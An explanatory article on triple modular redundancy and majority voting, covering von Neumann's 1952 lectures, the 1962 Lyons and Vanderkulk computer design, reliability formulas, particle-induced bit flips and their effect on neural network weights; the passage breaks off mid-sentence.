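# Triple modular redundancy, from the 1962 computer design to neural networks

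## What triple modular redundancy is and which faults it is meant for

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) keeps a computer's output correct when one part of the computer fails. Three identical units, called modules, do the same work on the same input. A much simpler part, the voter, passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If one module breaks, the other two outvote it and the machine keeps running without a pause. TMR needs three times the hardware, plus the voter. Engineers use it mostly in spacecraft and aircraft, where a wrong answer can be disastrous and nobody can stop to make repairs. More recently, researchers have tried the same arrangement on neural networks, the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence.

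The mathematician John von Neumann proposed majority voting in lectures in 1952. Lyons and Vanderkulk worked out how to design a whole computer that uses it in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962). A module can be any size, from a single logic gate or an adder to a complete computer.

### The vote on one bit

In the smallest case each module puts out one bit, a 0 or a 1. Call the three bits A, B and C. The voter computes the majority function:

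AB + BC + CA

Two letters side by side mean "and", and the plus sign means "or". The output is therefore 1 if A and B are both 1, or B and C are, or C and A are. In hardware this takes three "and" gates, one for each pair of modules, which feed a single "or" gate. The full list of cases is short:

| Modules that put out 1 | A, B and C read in order | Voter's output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | 0 |
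| one | 100, 010 or 001 | 0 |
| two | 110, 101 or 011 | 1 |
| all three | 111 | 1 |

Suppose the right answer is 1, but module B has broken and outputs 0. The voter receives 1, 0, 1. AB and BC are both 0, but CA is 1, so the voter outputs 1. Three bits always contain a matching pair, and the voter outputs the value of that pair. It does this without storing the right answer or working out which module broke.

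Most modules output words of more than one bit, and the simplest voter takes the majority at each bit position separately. This can recover the right word even when two of the three copies contain errors, as long as the errors are in different positions. For example, if the right word is 1011 and the copies read 1011, 0011 and 1010, the vote still yields 1011. A voter that compares whole words would find no majority, because all three differ. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, found both kinds in use.

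### Two copies or three

Two modules cost less than three, but if one outputs 1 and the other 0, comparing them shows only that something is wrong, not which output to trust. For the same reason, sailors had a rule to take one or three chronometers to sea, but never two.

With two copies (dual modular redundancy), something else has to deal with a mismatch, for example by restarting the system or repeating the calculation. Flad and colleagues describe an encryption circuit that holds its last output until its two copies match again. This stops the error from spreading, but the circuit produces no new output in the meantime. Barry Johnson, in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, gives satellites as a case where a short outage does little harm, so detecting a fault and recovering from it makes more sense than adding a third copy. A flight control computer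 cannot tolerate such an outage. With three modules, the correct output is still available when the fault occurs, which engineers call masking.

Five modules would tolerate two failures instead of one, and seven would tolerate three. Flad and colleagues judge that the added fault tolerance seldom justifies the extra hardware and more complicated voter, which is why three became the usual number.

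### Faults that stay and faults that pass

Johnson distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is a defect or disturbance in the hardware or software, an error is the wrong value that results, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that a user sees. TMR stops the error at the voter, before it can turn into a failure, but does not prevent the fault itself.

A permanent fault is a part that has broken and stays broken, such as a corroded metal line or a snapped bond. A transient fault leaves the hardware undamaged: a dip in the power supply or a passing particle produces a wrong value, and the same circuit works perfectly the next time. Engineers also call the resulting wrong value a soft error. (Johnson adds intermittent faults, which come and go repeatedly. A loose connection is the typical cause.)

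The voter corrects a single wrong input whether a permanent or a transient fault caused it. Lyons and Vanderkulk had permanent failures in mind and remarked that the same techniques help against both. A permanent fault leaves the trio with only two working modules until somebody repairs the third. A transient fault in a calculation disappears by itself, but one in stored data remains until something writes the correct value back. If a second copy of the same bit flips before then, the majority is wrong. Systems that store data in triplicate therefore need scrubbing, the regular rewriting of stored data with corrected values.

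### How a particle flips a bit

The transient fault that matters most here is the single-event upset, in which one ionizing particle changes a stored bit. Wang and Agrawal describe the process in *Single Event Upset*. The particle knocks electrons loose along its path, leaving a dense track of free electrons and "holes", the positively charged gaps where electrons used to be. Most of these would recombine, but where the track crosses a transistor's junction, the electric field there pulls the electrons and holes apart and sweeps charge into the circuit as a pulse of current lasting about 200 picoseconds. If the pulse delivers more than the critical charge for that point in the circuit, the voltage crosses the line between 0 and 1, and the memory cell switches to the opposite state and stays there.

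Some of the particles come from the chip's own packaging, where traces of uranium and thorium give off alpha particles. Manufacturers can largely remove that source with purer materials, but they cannot easily shield a chip from the neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. A neutron has no charge, so it ionizes nothing directly, but it can strike a silicon nucleus and produce charged fragments that do the damage. The neutron flux is about 40 times higher at 30,000 feet than at 5,000, according to figures from the chip maker Actel that Wang and Agrawal reproduce.

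On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 at 35,000 feet pitched down without any command from its pilots, and 22 people on board suffered minor injuries. According to *Single Event Upset*, an account by SIDC, Belgium's solar-monitoring centre, Airbus tested the possible causes on a simulator with real aircraft components and could rule out all but a particle strike on a flight control computer. Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft. It cited intense solar radiation, but no solar particle storm was under way that day, and SIDC considers a cosmic ray the likelier cause.

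Airliners have redundant computers so that one flipped bit does no harm. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that this one got through because a recent software release had added a function whose results the other channels did not cross-check. Daniels, a software engineer, presented this as a guess, since the American investigation was still open in May 2026. The guess is plausible, and it points to a real limit of TMR, which protects only the values that go through a vote. In the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues had kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, and restored a damaged copy from the others.

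### What a flipped bit does to a neural network

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding its inputs with learned numbers called weights or parameters. After training, the weights sit in memory, where a particle can flip their bits. Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits (*Guess My Weight*, 2026). Its value is (−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷, where s is the sign bit, f the fraction (at least 0 and below 1) and e the exponent field read as a whole number. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Take a weight of 0.5, for which s = 0, f = 0 and e = 126. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it to about 0.50000006, flipping the highest fraction bit changes it to 0.75, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit raises e from 126 to 254,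 and the weight becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) proves that, in general, exponent flips dominate the expected error. Even so, a huge weight need not change the network's answer. In an image-labelling network, *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that for some weights such a flip mattered only if it lowered the score of the winning class or raised the score of another. Wang and Agrawal give 1,000 errors per billion hours for each million bits as a realistic rate for one kind of on-chip memory. Ten million weights fill 320 million bits, so at that rate an unprotected copy would suffer one flip about every 130 days.

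### How much the vote gains

Let p be the probability that one module is wrong, either at the moment of the vote or by the end of a stated period. Assume the modules fail independently and the voter always works. The trio fails if two or three modules fail.

There are three ways to choose the two modules that fail, and each has probability p² × (1 − p), because the remaining module must work. That makes 3p²(1 − p) in all. The probability that all three fail is p³. The sum is

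3p² − 3p³ + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

Lyons and Vanderkulk wrote the same result in terms of reliability. If each module works with probability R, the trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³.

| One module fails with probability | Calculation | The trio fails with probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 − 0.000002 | 0.000298 | about 34 times |
| 0.1 | 0.03 − 0.002 | 0.028 | about 3.6 times |
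| 0.5 | 0.75 − 0.25 | 0.5 | none |

When p is small, triplication reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about 1/(3p), so reliable modules gain far more from it than unreliable ones. At p = 0.5 there is no gain. Above that, the trio is worse than a single module, because when each module is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. At p = 0.6, for example, the trio fails with probability 0.648. With permanent faults, p grows the longer a machine runs without repair, so triplication helps only for a limited time.

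Once one of the three modules has failed, both remaining modules have to work, and in the worst case the chance of failure is 2p − p², where p is each module's chance of failing. With p = 0.01, that is 0.0199, about twice the risk of a single module. The basic voter doesn't report the failed module, because it masks a permanent failure just as it masks a temporary error. Johnson describes designs that add fault detection and spare modules for this reason, at considerable expense.

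### The assumptions behind the formula

The benefit of triple modular redundancy depends mostly on the modules failing independently. The term 3p² is small only because two unrelated failures seldom coincide, and it doesn't account for common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several modules together. Suppose a module fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of that risk comes from a power supply that all three modules share. The trio then fails with probability of about 0.0012. This makes it about 8 times less likely to fail than one module, compared with 34 times if all failures were independent.

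Johnson accepts the assumption that copies fail independently for random hardware failures, but thinks it a poor one for external disturbances. It is even worse for software, since three processors that run the same faulty program will all make the same mistake. The assumption usually holds for particle strikes, because one particle tends to upset only one cell, and copies in separate places then fail separately. But Flad and colleagues warn that on chips with features smaller than 28 nanometres one strike can flip several bits at once, so designers have to keep the copies physically apart.

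The formula also assumes that all three modules receive the same, correct input. If a shared sensor or wire delivers a wrong value, all three modules work from it and the voter receives three matching wrong answers. Separate sensors remove that danger, but Johnson points out that two sensors seldom give exactly the same reading, so a strict majority vote may find no matching pair even in a healthy system. A common remedy is to take the middle of the three values.

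The formula assumes that the voter never fails, but a system with a single voter can be no more reliable than that voter. With p = 0.01, a voter that fails once in a thousand reduces the improvement from 34 times to just under eight, and one that fails with probability 0.0097 eliminates it. In practice, a voter has far fewer parts than the modules it serves and fails far less often, and many designs use only one. Others triplicate the voters too, so that each module in the next stage has its own. Even then, the three results must be combined into one somewhere. Johnson gives the example of a bank, which has to show its customer a single balance.

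## Von Neumann's 1952 lectures: voting with parts that make random errors

The formula 3p² − 2p³ assumes a voter that never fails. Von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), five lectures given at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. He asked whether a large machine could still give reliable answers if every component, including the voter, made random errors. Shannon (1958) pointed out in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote isn't enough, because the parts that take the vote are also unreliable. Checking their result requires further votes, which unreliable parts must also take.

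Von Neumann said that this work was prompted in part by discussions in 1951 with the physicists K. A. Brückner and Murray Gell-Mann. Gell-Mann recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he and Brückner had been studying randomly connected networks of majority-voting units, each right only slightly more than half the time. They hoped to prove that enough such units would make a reliable computer, and von Neumann visited as their consultant.

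### The majority organ

Von Neumann called a basic component an "organ", which could be a relay, a vacuum tube or an idealized nerve cell. His "majority organ" is the same component as the three-input voter.

The majority organ can also do the computing. With one input fixed at 0, it outputs the "and" of the other two, and with one input fixed at 1, it outputs their "or". It cannot produce "not" directly, because changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. Von Neumann got around this by carrying each bit on two lines, one with the bit and one with its opposite, so that swapping the lines negates it. A whole computer can therefore be built from majority organs. The voters in such a computer are the same kind of part as everything else, so there is no reason to expect them to fail less often.

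Each time an organ acts, it gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of its inputs and of every other error. These are transient faults, and they do their damage by accumulating. Take a memory that consists of one organ whose output feeds back into its input. If it starts with the right bit, the probability that it still holds that bit after s cycles is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ

If the part storing a bit has a probability ε = 0.005 of error in each cycle, the probability that its output still matches the original bit is 0.68 after 100 cycles and 0.503 after 500. By then the output has almost no connection with the stored bit. Von Neumann thought this was a worse problem than the occasional wrong answer.

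### The error of a voted line

Suppose that three lines should all carry the same bit, and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which von Neumann called Θ. The voter's output is wrong in two cases. Either most of the inputs are wrong and the voter works, which has probability (1 − ε)Θ, or most of the inputs are right and the voter errs, which has probability ε(1 − Θ). (If most inputs are wrong and the voter errs as well, the two mistakes cancel.) The new error probability is the sum:

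η' = (1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Three independent copies of this voted line can then feed another voter, with η' replacing η, and so on. The table shows how a line's error probability changes from a starting value of 0.1, both with fairly good organs and with bad ones.

| Votes so far | Error probability with ε = 0.005 | Error probability with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
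| 1 | 0.0327 | 0.2168 |
| 2 | 0.0081 | 0.2724 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.3093 |
| 4 | 0.0051 | 0.3367 |
| very many | 0.0051 | 0.5 |

To find the levels at which the error stops changing, set η' = η. One solution is η = ½, whatever the value of ε, because a majority of three coin tosses is itself a coin toss. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation:

(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0

Its solutions are

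η = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

Sun (2025) points out in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that the quadratic's discriminant gives the threshold, so there is no need to solve for the roots. The discriminant is (1 − 2ε)(1 − 6ε), which for ε below ½ is positive only if ε is less than 1/6.

Below that threshold there are two more fixed points, a low one, η₀, and its mirror image, 1 − η₀. Each vote improves a line with an error between η₀ and ½, but worsens a line with an error below η₀, because the voter adds more errors than it removes. Both lines approach η₀, which is therefore stable. A line that starts above ½ approaches 1 − η₀ instead, because the votes preserve the wrong bit. As ε rises to 1/6, the three fixed points merge at ½. From there on, every vote makes a line with an error below ½ less reliable, and with repeated voting its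 error approaches ½, the same as a coin toss.

When ε is small, η₀ is approximately ε + 3ε². For ε = 0.005, this gives about 0.0051, which agrees with the table. At ε = 0.08, the stable level is about 0.107.

### Why repeated triplication is impractical

Nearly all of that 0.0051 comes from the last voter, which again limits the reliability of the whole system. If each organ errs once in 200 operations, the machine gives a wrong answer at least once in 200, however many copies it contains.

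Voting also works only where the three inputs ought to agree. When a majority organ computes an "and", its inputs may rightly differ, and one wrong input can be enough to spoil the output. The error can then rise to as much as ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore alternated the two uses, with a layer of votes before each layer of computation. For the error to stay at or below some level η throughout the machine, it is enough that

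ε + 3[ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)] ≤ η

This has a useful solution only if ε is below 0.0073, a much stricter limit than 1/6. With ε = 0.005, the construction guarantees only that the error at each output stays below about 2.6 percent.

The limit of 0.0073 applies only to this construction, and von Neumann noted that extra rounds of voting at each step would relax it. The limit of 1/6 is more fundamental. According to Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that formulas of three-input gates, meaning circuits in which each gate feeds only one other, can compute any function reliably when ε is below 1/6 but not when it is 1/6 or above. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs the limit rises to 7/30, or about 0.233. They also cite their earlier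 bound for circuits of any shape, which rules out reliable computation with three-input gates once ε reaches about 0.21, so no circuit of Gell-Mann's barely-better-than-chance units could have worked if each unit had three inputs.

A more serious objection is the number of organs required. The three inputs of a voter must fail independently, so each needs its own copy of all the circuitry before it. That circuitry also contains voters, each of which needs three copies of everything before it. The number of organs therefore roughly triples with each step in the longest chain of operations, and a calculation μ steps deep takes about 3^μ organs. Von Neumann considered a depth of 160 unremarkable for a conventional calculation. That depth would require 2 × 10⁷⁶ organs, which was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe by the estimates of the time.

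### Multiplexing: bundles instead of single lines

The lectures instead recommend multiplexing, which replaces each line of the original design with a bundle of N lines and never reduces the result to a single line. A bundle stands for 1 if nearly all its lines carry a 1, and for 0 if nearly all carry a 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. One bad organ spoils one line in the bundle, which hardly matters when N is large.

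Von Neumann replaced each organ of the original design with a row of N organs, which he called the executive organ. The first organ in the row takes the first line of each input bundle, the second takes the second line, and so on. This does the required computation but weakens the signal. For example, a multiplexed majority organ with five-line bundles might receive two bundles that stand for 1, each with four of its five lines at 1, and a third with all its lines at 0. The output should be 1, but if the two stray zeros are in different positions, only three of the five output lines carry a 1. The share of wrong lines has doubled from 20 to 40 percent, and after a few such steps the bundle would no longer carry a usable signal.

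A restoring organ therefore follows each executive organ. It splits every line of the bundle into three, shuffles the resulting 3N lines, and feeds them in threes to N majority organs. If a fraction α of the incoming lines is wrong and the majority organs work correctly, about 3α² − 2α³ of the outgoing lines are wrong. This is the earlier formula, applied to a share of lines instead of a probability. A bundle with 20 percent of its lines wrong comes out with about 10.4 percent wrong.

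The shuffle is essential because, without it, the three copies of a line would all go to the same voter, which would only repeat the value they carried. The calculation requires the errors to be spread at random over the bundle at every stage. Von Neumann admitted that he had "carefully sidestepped" the problem of finding a suitable permutation, and later in the lectures he suggested one without proving that it works. It gives each line a binary code and moves the last digit of each code to the front.

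### How many lines it takes

For the full statistical analysis, von Neumann switched from the majority organ to the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. It has two inputs instead of three, which makes the calculation easier, and any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. Restoring a bundle takes two rows of them, because each row inverts the signal. With the executive row, that makes 3N gates for every gate in the original design.

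The best cutoffs were 93 and 7 percent, so a bundle stands for 1 if at least 93 percent of its lines carry a 1, and for 0 if at most 7 percent do. Multiplexing has its own error threshold, which is ε = 0.0107 for this design. If ε is at or above the threshold, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level no matter how many lines the bundles have. This threshold, too, depends on the design. Roy and Beiu, in *Majority Multiplexing*, obtained 0.0197 for three-input majority gates, which also need only 2N gates for each original one. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) gives the exact limit for formulas of NAND gates as about 0.089 in its table of results.

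For gates that err once in 200 operations (ε = 0.005), von Neumann calculated the probability that one multiplexed gate malfunctions in one operation:

| Lines in each bundle (N) | Gates replacing one gate (3N) | Probability of malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 60,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 75,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ |

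An editor's note in a later edition of the lectures gives corrected probabilities that are up to about five times as large as these, which barely changes the number of lines required. In the first row, the 3,000 gates are more likely to make an error than the single gate they replace. In later rows, the error probability falls extremely fast.

Von Neumann applied the figures to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it must perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, which requires bundles of 14,000 lines. At three organs per line, the 2,500 tubes become 105 million. His second example treated the human nervous system as 10¹³ organs, each acting ten times a second, with 10,000 years between serious errors. That is about two trillion times as many operations, but the bundle size N only doubles, to 28,000. Tan and colleagues state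 the general result that the overhead grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size, which von Neumann argued for and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved. This is far better than 3^μ, but von Neumann still called multiplexing impractical with the components of the day.

Most of that redundancy is needed because the assumed parts are so poor. Roy and Beiu considered a chip of 10¹² devices that must produce a correct output in a given clock cycle with 90 percent probability. If each device has a failure probability of at most 6.25 × 10⁻⁵, a redundancy of about 15 is enough. Their design uses bundles of 11 lines and restores them only at every third step. A final circuit must still turn the bundle into one answer, and Roy and Beiu assume, as others had, that this circuit practically never fails. Multiplexing therefore still depends on a reliable last voter, but only at the machine's output.

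The error model also simplifies real hardware. Von Neumann conceded that a constant ε was unrealistic, since an organ's error rate may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings, and may differ from one organ to the next. He did not carry out the harder calculation with varying error rates in the lectures.

### What engineers took from the lectures

Engineers mostly did not adopt the bundles of thousands of lines, but they kept the majority organ and the concern about transient faults. Lyons and Vanderkulk renamed the organ the "voting circuit" but used it mainly against permanent faults. One round of voting can be enough in practice because a real voter is much simpler than the module it checks, whereas in the lectures the two are equally complex. If a module consists of 1,000 organs, each with ε = 0.00001, and any one error spoils its output, the module is wrong about once in 100 operations.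 A single vote among three such modules reduces the error to about 0.0003, of which the voter contributes only 0.00001. Researchers still study the case in which every part is unreliable, including in networks of artificial neurons. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) builds the restoring vote into every neuron.

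## The 1962 design by Lyons and Vanderkulk

Lyons and Vanderkulk wanted a computer with a 95 percent chance of running for about 100 hours without repair, for space missions and certain military uses where nobody can replace a broken part. Digital systems of the time failed on average about once every 100 hours, which gave them only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. To reach 95 percent with a single copy of everything, engineers would have had to make every component last about twenty times as long.

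The paper came out in April 1962, when the military usually dealt with unreliable computers by installing two. The trade magazine Electronic Design reported in February 1961 that SAGE, an American air defence system, ran duplicate $12-million computers. Duplication worked on the ground, where technicians could repair one computer while the other took over. A satellite with two systems needs a mechanism to choose between them, and this mechanism failed in the Courier communications satellite of 1960. Triple modular redundancy needs no such mechanism, because all three modules stay connected to the voter.

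The paper's calculations deal with permanent failures. These accumulate in an unrepaired machine, so the length of the mission enters every formula.

### Three copies of a whole computer

If a machine fails at a constant rate, the probability that it survives to time t is

R = exp(−t/MTF)

where MTF is its mean time to failure. This describes a complex machine well as long as t is short compared with the life of a single component. Breuer and Carlan (1982), in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, add that the constant rate applies only after the weakest parts have failed and before the rest begin to wear out.

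Putting this R into the formula 3R² − 2R³ gives the reliability of three complete computers with a perfect voter:

R = 3 exp(−2t/MTF) − 2 exp(−3t/MTF)

| Length of mission | Reliability of one computer | Reliability of three computers with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MTF | 0.905 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 MTF | 0.607 | 0.657 |
| 0.69 MTF | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 MTF | 0.368 | 0.306 |
| 2 MTF | 0.135 | 0.050 |

Lyons and Vanderkulk had in mind a mission lasting about one mean time to failure (MTF). Triplicating the whole computer lowers its reliability over that time from 0.37 to 0.31. Triplication breaks even when a single computer's reliability is 0.5, at t = ln 2 × MTF, or 0.69 MTF.

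The trio's mean time to failure is also shorter, at 5/6 of a single computer's, according to the course notes *N-Modular Redundancy*. But the trio is far more reliable on short missions. If each computer has a mean time to failure of 100 hours, using three cuts the probability of failure during a 10-hour flight from 9.5 to 2.5 percent.

### Dividing the computer into modules

The remedy is to vote inside the computer as well as at its output. A module with a sixtieth of the components fails about a sixtieth as often as the whole machine. A 100-hour mission is then only a sixtieth of the module's mean time to failure, which is short enough for triplication to work very well.

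Let R₀ be the reliability of the original computer, and divide it into m equally reliable modules. The original computer works only if every module works, so each module must have reliability R₀^(1/m). Three copies of one module, with a perfect vote, have reliability

3R₀^(2/m) − 2R₀^(3/m)

The new computer works only if all m trios work. Its reliability is therefore

R = (3R₀^(2/m) − 2R₀^(3/m))^m

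For a mission of one MTF, R₀ = 0.368. With 60 modules, each module has a reliability of 0.9835 and each trio has a reliability of 0.99919. The 60 trios together have a reliability of 0.99919⁶⁰ = 0.953, which meets the target.

The 60 trios have as many component failures, on average, as three undivided computers. Both designs have three times as many components as the original, and an average of three fail during the mission. With undivided computers, failures anywhere in two different copies stop the machine, whereas the divided design spreads the failures over 180 modules and stops only if two copies of the same module fail.

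### Voters that can fail

By this formula, reliability always rises with the number of modules and approaches 1. But every extra module needs voters, which can also fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk used three voters per trio, one in front of each module of the next trio. Each voter receives all three outputs of the previous trio. If a voter breaks, it spoils the input of one module, and the next set of voters outvotes that module.

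A broken voter therefore has the same effect as a failure of the module it feeds, and the two can be treated as one unit that works only if both parts do. If the voting circuitry in front of one module has reliability Rᵥ, the unit has reliability RᵥR₀^(1/m), and the computer has

R = (3Rᵥ²R₀^(2/m) − 2Rᵥ³R₀^(3/m))^m

A module with several inputs needs a voter for each input, and Rᵥ is the combined reliability of those voters. Lyons and Vanderkulk thought 0.999 was a reasonable value for Rᵥ on a mission of one or two hundred hours.

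The table uses that value and a mission of one MTF. Its last column is for only one voter per trio, in which case the reliability of each trio is multiplied by Rᵥ, as in Breuer and Carlan's formula.

| Modules | Perfect voters | Three voters per trio | One voter per trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 0.773 | 0.769 | 0.765 |
| 60 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.897 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.965 | 0.878 |
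| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.964 | below 0.001 |

With one voter per trio, the computer's reliability peaks at about 0.90 with around 55 modules. With 1,000 modules, it is no more reliable than the original machine. Triplicated voters are therefore essential to the design if voters fail once in a thousand missions. Gurzi (1965), in *Estimates for Best Placement of Voters in a Triplicated Logic Network*, later worked out the best arrangement for single voters and estimated the best one for triplicated voters.

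Triplicated voters also have an optimum, but it comes much later. To find it, write a for −ln R₀ and b for −ln Rᵥ. A module and its voting circuitry together fail with a probability of about a/m + b. A trio fails when two such units fail, which has a probability of about 3(a/m + b)². Adding this up over m trios gives

−ln R ≈ 3m(a/m + b)² = 3(a²/m + 2ab + b²m)

The term a²/m comes from the modules and shrinks as they get smaller. The term b²m comes from the voters and grows with their number. The sum is smallest when these two terms are equal, at m = a/b. The best number of modules and the reliability it achieves are therefore

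m₀ = ln R₀ / ln Rᵥ

R_max = exp(−12 ln Rᵥ ln R₀)

For R₀ = 0.368 and Rᵥ = 0.999, the optimum is 1,000 modules and the maximum reliability is 0.988. At the optimum, a module is exactly as likely to fail as the voting circuitry in front of it. If both have constant failure rates, mission length cancels out of the ratio, so the same division is best for short and long missions.

The second formula also shows how reliable the voters must be. For a mission of one MTF, if the voting circuitry on each module has a failure probability above 0.0043, R_max falls below 0.95 and no choice of m can meet the target. For a module with four inputs, each voter's failure probability can be at most about 0.001.

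### Six times the equipment, or 3.2 times

A circuit's failure rate is roughly proportional to its number of components. At the optimum, the voters fail as often as the modules, so they must contain about as many components. The three copies of the computer take three times the original equipment, and the voters take another three times, for a total of six.

Lyons and Vanderkulk doubted that anyone would want to pay this much, and they showed that a far smaller number of modules does nearly as well. If the computer has K times the optimum number of modules, it takes 3(1 + K) times the original equipment. Its probability of failure is then about (1 + K)²/4K times the lowest achievable value. In the example, this gives the following choices:

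| Modules | Equipment compared with the original | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 3.2 times | 0.048 |
| 250 | 3.75 times | 0.018 |
| 500 | 4.5 times | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 6 times | 0.012 |
| 2,000 | 9 times | 0.013 |

Reaching the 95 percent target takes 67 modules, only seven more than with perfect voters, and 3.2 times the equipment. Increasing the equipment from 3.2 to 3.75 times cuts the risk by more than half, which seems worthwhile if the spacecraft can carry the weight. The risk barely falls between 4.5 and 6 times.

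A factor of 3.2 was about the minimum for masking faults at the time. In *Development of Techniques for Improving the Reliability of Digital Systems*, Goldberg, Minnick and Kautz (1962) reviewed the known methods for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and found that even the simplest needed at least three or four times the original circuitry. They had found solutions that used less for some particular circuits, but no general rule for when one exists. Detecting a single fault, by contrast, never required more than about twice the original circuitry.

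### Larger modules in later machines

Engineers soon moved further from the optimum, towards fewer and larger modules. According to *Redundancy*, a design guide from the NASA Office of Logic Design, early designers triplicated single gates and flip-flops (circuits that store one bit). As components improved, those parts failed too rarely, compared with a voter, to justify voters of their own, so designers preferred to triplicate whole memories or arithmetic units. By then, soldered joints and connector pins also accounted for much of the unreliability, and each additional voter added more of them.

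This agrees with the 1962 rule that a module should not be smaller than its voting circuitry. The rule also explains a difficulty with microprocessors. Because the whole processor is on one chip, it has few parts that can fail separately, but its many output lines all need voters. In *Microcomputer reliability improvement using triple-modular redundancy*, Wakerly (1976) warned that the voters in such small systems may contribute as much unreliability as the microprocessors.

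*Dependability Modeling and Optimization of Triple Modular Redundancy Partitioning for SRAM-based FPGAs* (Hoque, Ait Mohamed and Savaria, 2018) found the same kind of optimum in a model of a digital filter on a programmable chip. The model covers one month of operation in which particles flip the chip's stored bits and scrubbing repairs them every 15 minutes. With perfect voters, the probability of failure is 35 percent when the filter is triplicated as a whole, and 19, 10 and 6 percent when it is divided into two, four and eight triplicated modules. Each doubling of the number of modules cuts the risk by nearly half, as the term a²/m predicts.

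Hoque and colleagues then gave the voters a failure rate of 0.005 per hour, and four modules became better than eight. When they also assumed that one particle strike in a hundred flips two cells at once, two modules did best. Such a small optimum is expected, because this voter is far less reliable than the one in the 1962 example. The result is mainly useful as a warning that a designer who ignores voter failures will choose too many modules.

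The NASA guide raises a more basic objection. A designer might get a more reliable machine by putting the weight, volume and power that triplication uses into a better single computer. Lyons and Vanderkulk would not have disagreed, since they proposed redundancy as a supplement to the best available components and the simplest possible design.

### Modules of unequal reliability

So far all modules have been equally reliable. If they are not, the reliability is lower, by a factor of about

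exp(−3 Σ d²)

Here d is the difference between the logarithm of a module's reliability, including its voting circuitry, and the average, and the sum runs over all modules. Since d² is never negative, any difference between modules reduces the computer's reliability, and one very large module reduces it the most. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore advised dividing a computer into modules of nearly equal reliability.

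The computer with 60 modules and perfect voters had a reliability of 0.953. If one module accounted for a quarter of the machine's failures and the other 59 shared the rest equally, the reliability would drop to 0.85. By the exact formula, the large module's trio would fail with probability 0.125. Dividing the 59 small modules further would hardly help.

Equally reliable modules are hard to obtain. Breuer and Carlan point out that a designer has to divide a computer at the natural boundaries between its functions. Otherwise the connections between modules become too complicated, and a failure in one module can spread to the next. Apart from memory, which comes in standard blocks, hardly any two modules divided this way are equally reliable. Designers can add extra copies of the least reliable parts, but they can only approximate equal reliability because the number of copies must be a whole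 number.

### A part that feeds many modules

Parts that send their output to many others further complicate the design. The paper's example is the timing pulse generator, whose pulses keep the circuits in step. It is small and reliable, but it may feed dozens of modules. If every input has its own voter, a generator that drives n triplicated modules needs 3n voters for its output alone. Lyons and Vanderkulk suspected that so many voters could do more harm than good, and compared four ways of wiring the generator.

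The table applies their formulas to a generator that drives 67 modules with a joint reliability of 0.368. The generator and each voter fail with probability 0.001, and the calculation omits voters on other lines. Even with a perfect generator, the modules would fail with probability 0.0428.

| Wiring | Voters for the timing pulses | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three generators, with a voter at every module's input | 201 | 0.0485 |
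| Three generators, with three voters right behind them | 3 | 0.0452 |
| Three generators without voters, each driving one copy of every module | 0 | 0.0452 |
| One generator driving all three copies | 0 | 0.0437 |

The single generator, with no redundancy, does best. With three generators and no voters, the failure of one generator disables one copy of every module. The computer then needs both remaining copies of all 67 modules to last the mission, which has a probability of 0.368², or 0.135. A generator failure is thus fatal in about 86 percent of cases. Since any of the three generators can fail, the risk from this source is about 2.6 times that of a single generator.

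On a shorter mission, the remaining copies are more likely to survive, and the comparison turns around. If R is the joint reliability of the modules without redundancy, three generators carry 3(1 − R²) times the risk of one. The two wirings are equal when R² = 2/3, or

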